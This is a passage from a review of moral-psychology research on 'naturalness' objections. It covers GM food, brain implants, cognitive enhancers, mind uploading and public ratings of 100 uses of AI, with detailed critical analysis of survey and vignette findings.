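Inbar himself has moved some way towards this view. In *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, Inbar and Waldhof (2022) surveyed 3,025 Germans and again found that a large majority of opponents called risks and benefits irrelevant. But under further questioning, the same people often gave answers that did not fit an unconditional ban. Inbar and Waldhof advise reading the original answer as "an expression of a strong moral belief" rather than a literal policy.

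*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), the most recent survey, reports higher figures than the first. It used nationally representative samples with 1,599 people in total. Among opponents, 93.1% in France, 87.4% in Germany and 81.3% in the United States said they wanted a ban regardless of risks and benefits. These people were less willing than other opponents to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it. They also favoured stricter policies. European laws already prevent nearly all modified crops from being grown there.

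This does not refute the 2020 paper, even though it appeared five years later. The same team had presented almost exactly the same proportions, with the original wording of the question, in the slides *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* at a conference in November 2019, so it had probably collected the answers before Royzman's group published its clarified version. The 2025 paper adds evidence that people who accept the statement, whatever they understand by it, differ from other opponents in ways that matter politically.

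The slides also report the share of absolutists who changed their position after reading each counter-argument: 31% for a moral argument, about half that for an argument about safety, and only 9% for an answer to the charge of "playing God". If these results hold up, many people who say they ignore consequences can change their minds, but reassurance about safety is not the best way to persuade them.

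### Playing God and the critique of purity

People often complain that genetic engineering is "playing God." *David Magnus and Arthur Caplan*, a set of course notes on the work of two bioethicists, lists four meanings of this complaint. The first is hubris, the arrogance of transforming nature without understanding it and so causing unforeseen damage. In that sense, the complaint is partly a warning about risk. Someone else may mean that certain powers belong to God alone, and would object even if nothing could go wrong.

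In seven studies published in 2019 as *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young found that people condemn scientific procedures that they think involve playing God, and that people who dislike playing God in general are less willing to fund science. People also thought a new procedure involved more playing God than an established one, and reminding them of an existing case reduced their concern about other cases. These last two results suggest that novelty accounts for a good part of the reaction, since a strict religious prohibition should not lapse once a practice becomes common.

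In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2023), Kurt Gray and colleagues reviewed how psychologists use the term "purity" and found about nine different meanings, from respect for God to not eating revolting things. They argue that these meanings share only the absence of an obvious victim, so purity is a loose collection of themes in how people talk about morality and cannot be a separate source of moral judgement.

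Gray has long defended the rival theory that all moral judgement rests on perceived harm. His critique is stronger against purity as a mental mechanism than against purity as a description. People do say that some acts degrade the body even if nobody suffers, and researchers can call this reaction a purity intuition as long as they don't treat the label as an explanation. A high score on a purity scale might reflect religion, conservatism, dislike of odd behaviour or a vague sense of danger, so researchers have to rule these out before concluding that purity explains people's opposition.

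### How much of the original claim survives

The finding that many people say they would ban GM food regardless of its benefits has held up in three countries, but the evidence doesn't support taking their answers literally, and one of the original authors no longer interprets them that way. Almost nobody keeps to that position once the question is clear and they can accept its premises. The answers are still a useful sign of strong moral conviction, which is associated with support for strict laws.

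Two rival teams, using different questionnaires, have found that people who call many things disgusting are somewhat more likely to oppose GM food. The evidence that disgust causes the opposition is poor. Suspicion and worry fit opponents' descriptions of themselves better than disgust does, and perceived risk is a better predictor of support for restrictions.

There is also reason to doubt that GM food offends people mainly because they eat it. In Royzman's study, students who wanted to restrict GM food also tended to want to restrict nuclear power and stem cell research, which don't involve eating anything. With 130 students the result is only suggestive, but it fits a general wariness of strange technology at least as well as a fear of contamination.

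### Five predictions for implants, drugs and AI

Research on naturalness and GM food leads to five predictions about newer technologies. Some would come true under almost any theory, so other possible explanations for each result matter.

1. People will accept an intervention that restores a lost ability before they accept the same intervention as an enhancement. Anyone who weighs consequences should make this distinction, since a patient has more to gain. Someone who thinks that electrodes defile the brain should object in both cases, unless what offends her is the enhancement itself. A large gap would therefore be evidence against absolute opposition to implants.

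2. People will accept a drug or device less readily than training that has the same effect. Research on food additives and steroids points this way. The comparison is informative only if participants believe that the drug is as safe as the training, and the experiments on identical products suggest that many will not.

3. People will reject AI that deals with the body or with intimate life more than clerical AI that carries equal risk. A purity intuition predicts this gap. General unease about unfamiliar technology predicts a smaller one, or none. Moralization could also narrow it over time, if people came to see ordinary office uses of AI as wrong in themselves.

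4. A minority will go on objecting after they have seen good evidence of safety. The GM studies give little idea how large it will be, since their estimates for Americans run from 53%, in the slides that Inbar and colleagues showed in 2019, down to almost nobody. Researchers would have to check whether the remaining objectors believed the evidence, because someone who distrusts a safety trial is still worried about safety.

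5. Objections will weaken as a technology becomes familiar. Waytz and Young's results support this, and Inbar, Phelps and Rozin (2020), in *Recency negativity*, found that people evaluate newer food crops less favourably. Knowledge may help too. Neuroscience News' *Would you eat genetically modified food if you understood the science* describes surveys in three countries in which knowledge of GM food predicted attitudes far better than education, age or income did. But the people who most need information may not look for it: Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, found that the strongest opponents knew least about genetics and thought they understood GM food best.

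GM food doesn't clearly fit the prediction about familiarity. American opposition was still widespread when Scott, Inbar and Rozin published their survey, although GM food had been in general use for about twenty years. But many Americans were probably eating modified maize and soya without knowing it, and people can't get used to something they don't know they have. Bank customers may likewise not know that their bank has handed their accounts to an AI agent, whereas patients with brain implants know they have them.

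## Experiments on brain implants and cognitive enhancers

Psychologists have tested the predictions about enhancement and training mainly with vignette experiments. Participants read a short story about someone who uses a drug or device, and then judge what that person did. Researchers randomly assign participants to versions of the story that differ in one detail. If one version gets clearly better ratings than another, the changed detail is probably the reason.

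In *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction*, Martín, Rueda and colleagues described a fictional attention drug called Biaxonadil. In one version, Mary, a healthy 44-year-old researcher, takes it to get a more senior job in her laboratory. In another, a patient takes it for a condition such as narcolepsy. In both versions, trials have shown the drug to be completely safe.

Participants may not believe that statement, and they may fill in other details. Their answers also had no consequences for them. The experiments on implants and brain stimulation described below all predate China's approval of NEO, so participants were judging products that nobody could buy. Researchers can randomly assign stories but not personalities, so any link between a person's sensitivity to disgust and their disapproval of implants is only a correlation.

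### The same drug for a patient and for a healthy person

Martín and colleagues wrote six pairs of stories in which a patient and a healthy person use the same intervention. Three pairs involved drugs for memory, attention or emotional stability, and the others involved muscle growth, height and facial symmetry. Each participant read one story and answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Half were about the person who used the intervention, and half were about whether a government adviser should recommend legalising it.

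Among 347 Spanish adults, average approval was 7.80 for treatment and 5.81 for enhancement. In a second experiment with 501 Spanish speakers, the averages were 8.35 and 6.91. The gap in the first experiment was smallest for height (d = 0.52) and largest for the attention drug (d = 1.39). That gap was nearly as large for the legal questions (1.67 points) as for the questions about the individual (1.92 points), so people who had doubts about a healthy user mostly had doubts about legalisation too. Average approval of enhancement was still above the midpoint of the scale in both experiments.

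The drug is equally artificial whether Mary or a patient takes it, so its artificiality can't explain the gap. If naturalness matters, it must be because people find it unnatural for a mind to work above its normal level. But the stories also differ in more ordinary ways. The patient needs the drug more, and Mary is taking it to get ahead of her colleagues.

Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018), in *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, found a smaller gap for a fictional brain stimulator called Ceremode. They surveyed 894 people online. About half imagined using the device on themselves and half on others. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to use it for each of 16 abilities, both to repair the ability after a brain injury and to enhance it in a healthy person. The instructions ruled out side effects.

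Willingness was on average 0.40 points lower for enhancement than for repair, but the two groups differed greatly. The table gives the differences in points on the five-point scale, calculated from the coefficients in the paper's statistical model. "Core" traits are those people consider central to who they are, such as kindness and empathy, while "peripheral" abilities include reflexes and rote memory.

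| Difference in willingness | Using the device on others | Using it on oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement compared with repair | −0.63 | −0.16 |
| Core traits compared with peripheral abilities | +0.18 | −0.17 |

The paper gives the first of these figures as −6.317, which is impossible on a five-point scale. The standard error and test statistic beside it show that the decimal point is misplaced.

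People who imagined using Ceremode on themselves made little distinction between repair and enhancement. Naturalness bias does not easily explain this, because enhancing a healthy brain should seem just as unnatural when the brain is one's own. The gap was larger when people considered its use by others, which seems more like rationing. According to the instructions, the devices were in short supply, and most people would give a scarce device to an injured stranger before a healthy one. However, Medaglia and colleagues recruited the two groups through separate surveys, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

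They also told participants to use the whole scale from 1 to 5, which may have exaggerated the differences. When they later asked whether each use was morally acceptable, this time with no limit on supply, repair again scored higher than enhancement, but the median answer was "agree" for both.

### Implants that restore, perfect or exceed human ability

Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues (2022), in *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed*, ran six vignette experiments on brain implants. Five concerned memory, and the other had separate parts on general intelligence and emotional stability. They compared implants that relieve an ailment, implants that bring someone up to the best level humans achieve, and implants that give superhuman ability. They measured overall approval, perceived fairness and dehumanization (seeing the person with the implant as less than fully human).

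People generally approved of relieving ailments, and even of reaching the best human level, but were more opposed to superhuman ability. Americans overall may be more cautious, since Pew Research Center found people closely divided over an implant that only restored someone's own peak ability.

Approval of medical implants is evidence against widespread absolute opposition. However, opposition does not grow at the line between treatment and enhancement. An implant that raises an average person to the best human level is an enhancement on the normal-function account, yet people generally approved of it.

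Opposition to superhuman implants could reflect a sense that people should respect the limits of human nature. It could equally reflect concerns about fairness, since no amount of practice would let a rival catch up, or about risk, since nobody knows how a superhuman memory would affect the person who had it. The size of the change may also matter, because going from memory loss to superhuman recall is a bigger jump than going to normal recall. A cleaner comparison would use two implants that each let a person remember the same number of extra words, with one raising recall to just below the human record and the other to just above it.

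Koverola and colleagues found that people who had read or watched more science fiction approved of implants more. People condemned implants more if they were more sensitive to sexual disgust or scored higher on the "binding" moral foundations, which are concerns about loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers describe both traits as typical of a conservative worldview. But Medaglia and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally willing to use Ceremode.

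Some specialists have reservations too. According to *Researchers’ Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement*, 43% of the researchers interviewed had ethical doubts about enhancing people with electrodes deep in the brain, even if the risks were minimal. One compared it to excessive plastic surgery and found something "grotesque" about it. Others worried about changing someone's character, about military uses, or about using such a powerful technology for inessential purposes. Only some of these objections are about naturalness.

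### Mind uploading and sexual disgust

Mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer, is more extreme than any implant. If purity intuitions affect how people judge technology, they should be easy to detect here. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in total. Participants read about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his brain cells one at a time and copy them to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

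The pilot study surveyed 268 Americans online. Participants who scored higher on a purity questionnaire condemned the scientist more, as did more religious participants. Science fiction fans condemned him less. The links with purity and science fiction appeared again in all three Finnish studies. The link with religion disappeared in Finland once the researchers took moral values into account.

Two of the Finnish studies took place in a public library and tested details of the story. In one, 160 people each read that the scientist had moved his mind into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The choice of destination made no clear difference to their approval, although with about 40 people per version the study could have missed a modest effect. In the other, the scientist swallowed the machines in a capsule instead of injecting them, as he had in the earlier studies.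 Whether his heart stopped or kept beating did not matter to the 221 participants.

This second library study also measured three kinds of disgust sensitivity. Sexual disgust (e.g. at hearing two strangers have sex) predicted disapproval even after the researchers controlled for purity. Disgust at pathogens (e.g. stepping in dog mess) and at moral offences (e.g. shoplifting) did not. A survey of 303 Finnish students also found the link with sexual disgust.

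The effects in the student survey were modest. Other things equal, someone at the top of the sexual disgust scale rated uploading about one point lower than someone at the bottom, with both measured on seven-point scales. The most devoted science fiction fans rated it about 1.3 points higher than people with no interest in the genre. Sexual disgust, interest in science fiction and purity together explained only about 9% of the variation in students' answers.

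It isn't clear why sexual disgust should matter when nothing in the story is sexual. Laakasuo and colleagues speculate that people may disapprove of treating a mind as a mere object, noting that some items on the sexual disgust scale also involve being treated as an object. They call for research into the reason. *Moral psychology and artificial agents (part two)*, a later review chapter, goes further and attributes the condemnation of implants and uploading to innate sexual disgust mechanisms, but correlations between questionnaires can't establish that.

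Gender may also explain the link, since women tend to score higher than men on sexual disgust and the analyses that include sexual disgust leave gender out. People did not find the scientist's behaviour very disgusting or "dirty", with average ratings between 2.7 and 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. As with GM food, disgust sensitivity predicts some of the disapproval, but the usual signs of contamination, such as nausea or fear of germs, do not.

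Beliefs about death and the soul offer another explanation. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) reports a survey of 1,007 people in which approval of uploading was highest among those who expected no afterlife (4.58 out of 7), lower among those who were unsure (4.21) and lowest among believers (3.91). A believer may think the scientist has killed himself and left his soul behind, which is an objection about harm, though a researcher might classify it under purity.

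Laakasuo and colleagues argue that people do not see mind uploading as suicide, because participants in their library study who condemned suicide were more favourable to uploading. But they also state that high scores on their suicide scale mean approval of suicide, which would reverse the result. One of these two statements must be wrong, so the finding is unreliable.

### Fairness and undeserved success

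Fairness is a strong alternative to naturalness as an explanation for opposition to study drugs. *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable?* (Faber, Savulescu and Douglas, 2016) took two possible explanations from the philosophical literature. People may think that a drug gives its users an unfair advantage, so they deserve their rewards less, or that success with a drug is hollow and therefore undeserved.

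*Enhancement and desert* summarises an experiment by Faber's group in which someone succeeds at a demanding mental task, either with or without an enhancing drug. Participants gave the drug user less credit and thought the success less deserved. People could make both judgements without believing that the drug is unnatural. For example, a student who pays another student to write her essay also deserves less credit, though nobody would call the essay artificial.

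An achievement can seem hollow without being unfair. A retired man who takes a pill to learn Italian for pleasure has no rivals, so he gains no unfair advantage. If people still think less of his Italian, they must have another reason, such as a belief that achievements should come from effort. Mary has rivals, so her story raises both concerns.

Unequal access is one possible source of unfairness, so Martín and colleagues varied it in their first experiment. In the story, a small minority, about half or a large majority of the people who wanted the intervention could get it. Approval of enhancement hardly changed. They report that Mihailov and others found something similar in 2021. Equal access to a stimulant was not enough to remove disapproval in competitive settings, but concerns about unfairness faded when competitors also used the stimulant widely.

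Martín and colleagues then varied how many people in the target group used the intervention. Approval of enhancement was 0.80 points higher when about half used it than when only 10–20% did, and it rose no further when 80–90% used it. Approval of treatment did not depend on how common the intervention was.

If the three groups were of equal size, the overall average of 6.91 implies that enhancement scored about 6.4 when it was rare and 7.2 when it was common. Treatment averaged 8.35 throughout, so the gap between treatment and enhancement was about 2.0 points when enhancement was rare and 1.2 when it was common. By this rough estimate, wide use removed about two-fifths of the gap.

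Wide use might make an enhancement more acceptable because its users would no longer have an advantage over other people. Martín and colleagues also suggest that people take wide use as a sign of safety. If so, some participants did not believe the story's assurance that the drug was safe. A third possibility is that common things seem less unnatural, but the experiment cannot test this because the researchers did not ask how unnatural the interventions seemed.

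The result supports the prediction that objections weaken as a technology becomes familiar. Martín and colleagues give coffee as a historical parallel. In the seventeenth century, Sultan Murad IV banned drinking it in public in the Ottoman capital, partly because he feared its stimulating effects would unsettle the social order. Today few people think that drinking coffee before an exam is cheating, although caffeine is also a drug that healthy people take to stay alert.

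### The core self and dehumanization

People may also fear that an enhancement will change who they are. Medaglia and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin in which healthy young adults were reluctant to take drugs to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to their identity. Someone might accept a pill for better reflexes but refuse one for greater kindness, even though the pills are equally artificial.

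Medaglia and colleagues expected the same pattern for brain stimulation and concluded that they had not found it, because overall willingness was about equal for core and peripheral traits. But that overall figure combines a slightly lower willingness to change core traits than peripheral ones in oneself (−0.17 points) with a slightly higher willingness to do so in others (+0.18). Riis, Simmons and Goodwin had asked people about taking the drugs themselves, so their result should be compared with the figure for oneself, which is in the same direction.

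The effect is small, however, and combines repair with enhancement. It also explains little of the opposition to drugs for memory and attention, which people consider peripheral abilities. By this account, people should worry more about mood and empathy implants than about the memory implants in most of Koverola's experiments.

Dehumanization is harder to separate from purity, since both involve a sense that something has degraded a person. If dehumanization explains the objections, people should object more as the enhanced person becomes less like an ordinary human. Laakasuo and colleagues varied where the scientist's mind went, thinking that people might tolerate a move to an android body or a chimpanzee more than a move to a computer, because the first two seem more similar to us. They found no clear difference, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, because the study was small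 and uploading may be so strange that the destination hardly matters.

### A pill against a video game

The experiments so far vary the purpose of an intervention or its recipient. *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally* (Specker, Schermer and Reiner, 2017) varied the method instead. It used a story about a 13-year-old who bullies another child at school and could join a four-week programme to increase empathy. The programme involved either taking a daily pill or playing a daily video game, and the story described both versions as equally safe and effective.

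The 293 American participants rated the programme from 0 (a bad idea) to 100 (a good idea). The video game scored 42 points higher than the pill (d = 1.38), a very large effect. The gap was similar if the school required the bully to take part. It was smaller, at 27 points, for children who had not bullied anyone but were likely to, according to a test. Participants were also much more willing to play the game themselves than to take the pill (a gap of 39 points).

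When the researchers asked for reasons, many participants turned out not to have accepted that the programmes were equally safe and effective. Those who had read about the game often praised its safety, while those who had read about the pill worried about side effects. The researchers counted 202 objections across both programmes:

- 34% were that drugs should not be used, either because they are artificial, because behaviour problems do not call for drugs, or because the child was not ill
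- 18% were that the programme was superficial and did not deal with the cause
- 16% expressed doubt that it would work
- 15% were that other approaches should come first
- 8% were about safety

Artificiality appears only in the first group of objections, which also includes two other complaints. People's stated reasons are an imperfect guide to their motives, but these reasons give little support to the idea that naturalness accounts for most of the 42 points.

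People preferred the video game to the pill, although a video game is not natural by any ordinary standard and the story described the pill as "based on the natural hormone oxytocin". This also suggests that they were not simply choosing whatever seemed closer to nature. They seem to have wanted the child to learn something. Specker and colleagues similarly suggest that the public wants a bully to understand why bullying is wrong, not just to behave better.

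This concern may not apply to every cognitive enhancer. A child who stops bullying because of a pill may have learned nothing about right and wrong, but a student who remembers more French vocabulary because of a pill has still learned the vocabulary. People may also be especially reluctant to give drugs to children. For both reasons, the gap between a memory pill and memory training could be much smaller than the gap between the empathy pill and the game.

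### How much of the gap is left for naturalness

As predicted, people accept treatment more readily than enhancement for attention drugs, brain stimulators and implants. Martín and colleagues cite research in which this gap remains when the two improvements are of similar size, but the same improvement can matter more to a patient. Remembering ten more names may let someone with memory loss recognise her neighbours again, while it may only save a healthy person some awkwardness at parties.

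In Martín's second experiment, approval of treatment and approval of an enhancement in common use differed by about 1.2 points out of 10. This gap includes any effect of naturalness, but also the patient's greater need, any doubts about safety and any remaining sense of unfairness. Two of the six questions in the approval score were about fairness, so the score can't separate fairness from the other factors. The gap was 0.8 points smaller when the enhancement was widely used, and some of that change could also reflect naturalness if rare things seem more unnatural.

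The results for Ceremode suggest that naturalness plays a small part. With side effects ruled out and no other person's needs to consider, the gap was only 0.16 points, or 4% of the scale's range. However, brain stimulation may seem less invasive than surgery, and the description of Ceremode did not specify whether the device went inside the head. The gap could be larger for an implant surgically placed in a healthy brain.

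Naturalness could explain more of people's objections at superhuman levels of ability, where need no longer explains them. It may also matter in the choice between a drug and training. People strongly preferred the video game to the pill, as the prediction about training implies, but their comments suggest that learning and safety mattered at least as much as artificiality. Researchers could test this better by offering healthy adults the same gain in memory from daily practice, a pill, a stimulating headband or an implant, checking whether they believed the risks were equal, and asking how unnatural each method seemed.

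## How people judge different uses of AI

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had Americans judge 100 uses of AI and asked directly how unnatural they seemed. Most experiments on implants and enhancing drugs did not ask this. The uses included tasks that AI agents already do and a few that involve physically merging a body with AI. All of them are artificial, so differences in how unnatural they seem must come from what the AI does and for whom.

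### One hundred uses and five qualities

The 589 participants came from Prolific, an online research panel, and matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person saw 12 uses of AI, drawn at random from either 50 personal or 50 organizational ones, so each use received about 70 ratings. Participants first reported their experience with these uses. For each use, they then ticked any of five qualities that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Finally, they rated how acceptable each use was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The acceptability rating mostly measures moral approval, not support for a ban.

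A use's score for a quality is the share of raters who ticked it. For example, 97% ticked "unnatural" for a romantic relationship with an AI robot, so its unnaturalness score is 0.97. The researchers tried 12 qualities in a pilot survey of 120 people and kept the five that best predicted acceptability. The final list had no box for disgust or defilement, so a participant who felt that a robot lover degrades a person would probably have ticked "unnatural". The score can therefore include purity intuitions as well as a preference for natural things.

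The average rating was below the neutral midpoint of 4 for 61 of the 100 uses. The researchers set out to collect consequential uses, so this does not mean that Americans reject most AI. People were most favourable to thanking an AI assistant (6.01), office tasks such as drafting emails (5.88) and ordering groceries automatically (5.74). They were least favourable to letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons (1.31) or conventional ones (1.34). Ratings were only slightly higher for a robot that delivers babies (1.75) and merging a pet with AI to make it cleverer (1.77).

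People accepted AI agents less for jobs with higher stakes. Answering social messages on someone's behalf scored 4.43 for acceptance, trading stocks 4.00, managing electricity and water systems 3.51, and controlling air traffic without human oversight 2.20. No more than 38% of people called any of these uses unnatural, but more than three-quarters called each of the last three risky. People seem to doubt these agents mostly because of what could go wrong.

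### How much the five qualities predict

Eriksson and colleagues tested how well the five qualities predict a use's average acceptability. For each of the 100 uses, they estimated how much weight each quality had among the other 99, then applied those weights to the one left out. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance, far more than the 50% target they had set in advance. With risk and benefit alone, the figure fell to 69.6%. Dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability therefore add about 22 percentage points together, but this comparison does not isolate unnaturalness's contribution.

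An earlier German study, which Eriksson and colleagues cite, explained people's views of 71 AI scenarios almost entirely by risk and benefit. Its participants judged the value of AI's capabilities and their results, whereas participants in the American study judged decisions to use AI in a particular way. People may weigh more moral considerations when judging a decision than when judging an invention.

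The 91.4% figure applies to ratings averaged over about 70 people, which smooths out individual differences. Differences between uses account for only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings, and the rest comes from chance and differences between people. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the shared qualities of a use predict about a third of the variance in individual ratings.

The prediction may also be partly circular. The same people ticked the qualities and then rated acceptability a few minutes later, so someone who disliked a use may have ticked every bad quality on the list. The order could matter too, since calling something unnatural reminds a person of a reason to reject it.

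The researchers' strictest check deals with part of this problem. For each use, they calculated scores for the five qualities separately among people who found it acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, then averaged the two groups' scores. This kept a use from getting a high unnaturalness score just because many people disliked it. The adjusted scores still predicted 46.6% of the variance.

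This check corrects too much if people reject driverless planes because they think them risky, since averaging the two groups then removes some of the real effect of risk. It may also correct too little, because it puts people who are appalled by a use in the same group as people who are mildly against it, and those who are appalled may tick more boxes. The 46.6% is a sensible cautious estimate, but not a guaranteed minimum.

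Across the 100 uses, supporters and opponents largely agreed about which were risky (a correlation of 0.69) and agreed fairly well about which were unnatural (0.55), but they hardly agreed about which were beneficial (0.20). Of the five qualities, benefit therefore seems the most likely to reflect whether a person already approved.

### Merging with AI to recover or to improve

For the 40 personal uses that involve doing something with AI, as opposed to treating it well or badly, the fitted equation is:

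acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

Each quality runs from 0 to 1. If everyone calls one use unnatural and nobody calls another unnatural, but the two are otherwise the same, the equation puts them 1.59 points apart on the seven-point scale. The table gives the scores for four uses.

| Use of AI | Risk | Benefit | Dishonesty | Unnaturalness | Reduced accountability | Observed acceptability |
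|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging with AI to enhance cognition | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 2.70 |
| Merging with AI to regain a physical ability | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 4.36 |
| Romantic relationship with an AI robot | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 1.89 |
| AI that trades and makes other financial decisions on its own | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 4.00 |

For cognitive enhancement, the equation gives 3.90 − 0.59 + 0.76 − 0.20 − 1.02 − 0.02 = 2.83, close to the observed 2.70. For regaining a physical ability, it gives 3.90 − 0.40 + 1.71 − 0.06 − 0.70 − 0.01 ≈ 4.45, compared with an observed 4.36. For both pairs of uses, the next table subtracts the terms for one use from those for the other to show how much each quality contributes to the predicted gap.

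| Source of the gap | Regaining an ability over enhancing cognition | Trading over robot romance |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | +0.95 | +0.84 |
| Unnaturalness | +0.32 | +1.37 |
| Risk | +0.20 | −0.37 |
| Dishonesty | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Reduced accountability | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Predicted gap | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Observed gap | 1.66 | 2.11 |

Perceived benefit accounts for 59% of the predicted gap in acceptability between recovery and enhancement, and unnaturalness for 20%. If people had found cognitive enhancement no more unnatural than recovery, its predicted acceptability would have risen only from 2.83 to 3.15, compared with 3.79 if they had thought it as beneficial as recovery. This agrees with the vignette experiments, in which a patient's greater need explained most of the gap between treatment and enhancement better than naturalness did.

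The two uses differ in more than their purpose, since one concerns the mind and the other the body. Also, with only about 70 raters per use, the 0.20 difference in unnaturalness could plausibly be as small as 0.04 or as large as 0.36.

A third use, AI as a daily assistant for people with cognitive disabilities, helps isolate the effect of merging. People rated it at 5.62, 1.26 points above merging with AI to regain a physical ability. Both uses help people with impairments, and their perceived risk was similar (0.36 and 0.38). In the equation, benefit and unnaturalness each explain almost half of the gap. Naturalness may therefore matter more when people compare a device inside the body with one outside it than when they compare a patient with a healthy user.

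### Robot romance and automated trading

The other pair of uses gives the opposite result. More people saw risk in automated trading than in a romance with a robot, yet trading was 2.11 points more acceptable. Unnaturalness accounts for 1.37 points of the predicted gap of 1.95, or 70%. Perceived benefit adds another 43%, while the greater perceived risk of trading narrows the gap. If people had called the romance no more unnatural than trading, its predicted acceptability would have been 3.27 rather than 1.91. That would still have been on the unacceptable side, because so few people thought the romance would benefit anyone.

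The equation was fitted to the same 40 uses it describes, so these calculations divide up known gaps and do not test whether unnaturalness caused them. Eriksson and colleagues report a correlation of −0.62 between unnaturalness and benefit across all 100 uses. When two qualities usually vary together, a regression has little information to separate their effects, and slightly different data could change how much is attributed to each.

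The benefit scores may themselves reflect how unnatural people found each use. To tick the box, people had only to think that a use "creates benefit to someone", and a lonely person who enjoys a robot's company would seem to qualify. Yet 89% left it blank for the robot romance. Some of them may have refused to call the relationship beneficial because they found it unnatural, in which case the calculation understates the influence of unnaturalness. The same could be true of cognitive enhancement, which only 28% thought would benefit anyone, even though a sharper mind benefits its owner almost by definition.

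Research on disgust and GM food had implied that people would reject AI in intimate life more than clerical AI of equal risk. Four uses with the same risk score, 0.33, allow a rough test:

| Use of AI | Acceptability | Unnaturalness | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual relationship with an AI robot | 1.99 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Spiritual guidance from AI | 3.03 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| AI that analyses a user's personality and suggests improvements | 4.99 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
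| Detecting fraud in financial transactions | 5.60 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The prediction holds for these uses, and acceptability falls as unnaturalness rises. But benefit also falls, so the ratings cannot show that unease about intimacy is the whole explanation. The equation predicts an acceptability of 2.40 for sex with a robot, higher than the actual 1.99. The difference could reflect an extra objection such as disgust, but it is not much larger than the equation's typical error for personal uses, about 0.3 points.

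People do not always resist AI that involves the body. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), another study of people's reasons for accepting or rejecting AI, found that they accepted AI for personal health more readily than AI that replaces workers. Some participants objected that AI lacks empathy, which they considered essential to being human. This is an objection to machines in human roles, not to machines near the body.

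### What people mean by "unnatural"

People found some uses of AI quite acceptable despite their high unnaturalness scores. Most people (58%) thought it unnatural to rely on AI for emotional support in a crisis, while 42% thought it unnatural to rely on an AI psychologist as one's main source of mental health care. Yet emotional support scored 4.25 for acceptability and the psychologist only 3.14. People considered emotional support much less risky (0.37 against 0.81) and more beneficial (0.62 against 0.35), which outweighed its seeming less natural.

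When people rate ways of treating AI, they often seem to use "unnatural" to mean just "odd." Almost half of participants (46%) called it unnatural to apologize to an AI system after giving it confusing instructions, and 65% said the same of a business that requires staff to treat AI with professional courtesy, but both scored above the midpoint for acceptability. An apology does not seem to defile anything, and apologizing to a chatbot is no more artificial than asking it for a recipe.

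Participants also accepted an organization shutting down an AI system that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing (5.24), but they rejected deceiving AI systems or forcing them to act against their programming. In the 2026 journal version, Eriksson and colleagues explain this as a judgement of human conduct, in which lying and coercion seem wrong regardless of the target, while switching off a machine seems a legitimate way to control it.

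Unnaturalness also matters for organizational uses of AI. Its weight in the equation was −2.62 across 40 such uses, compared with −1.59 for personal uses. Fewer people described organizational uses as unnatural, with scores ranging from 0.08 for office tasks to 0.75 for robot-assisted childbirth. The organizational use with the highest score loses about 1.8 points relative to the one with the lowest, compared with about 1.4 for personal uses. The feeling that a machine does not belong in a role can therefore count against it in a courtroom or hospital at least as much as in private life.

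Across all 100 uses, the correlation between unnaturalness and perceived risk was only 0.18. The uses people find most unnatural are mostly not the ones they find most dangerous, so someone who judged how dangerous an AI use is by how unnatural it seems would often contradict their own assessment of the risks.

### Experience with AI

People with more personal experience of AI found its uses more acceptable overall, but the correlation was 0.22, equivalent to about 5% of the variation between people. The link was stronger for experience with a particular personal use (typical correlation 0.34). Eriksson and colleagues found that people with experience of a use saw more benefit in it and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness. These differences statistically accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance.

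The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which acceptable uses spread, more people try them, and acceptance rises further. This would fit the prediction that objections weaken with familiarity. But the survey data were all collected at one time, and people who already approve of something are more likely to try it. The researchers reply that experience also went with acceptance for organizational uses, which people often encounter without choosing them. That is a fair point, though the typical correlation there was only 0.21. We would expect a drop of this size if choice explained some of the link for personal uses.

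Americans' attitudes toward AI have become more negative since 2021, which does not support a simple forecast of growing acceptance. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports results from the Sentience Institute, a think tank that has asked Americans the same questions since 2021. In 2021, 69% thought that sentient AI would be harmful to people, and in 2026 more than 82% did. The share who agreed that AI deserves respect fell from about 75% to 63%. Over the same period, chatbots went from a curiosity to something that many people use every day.

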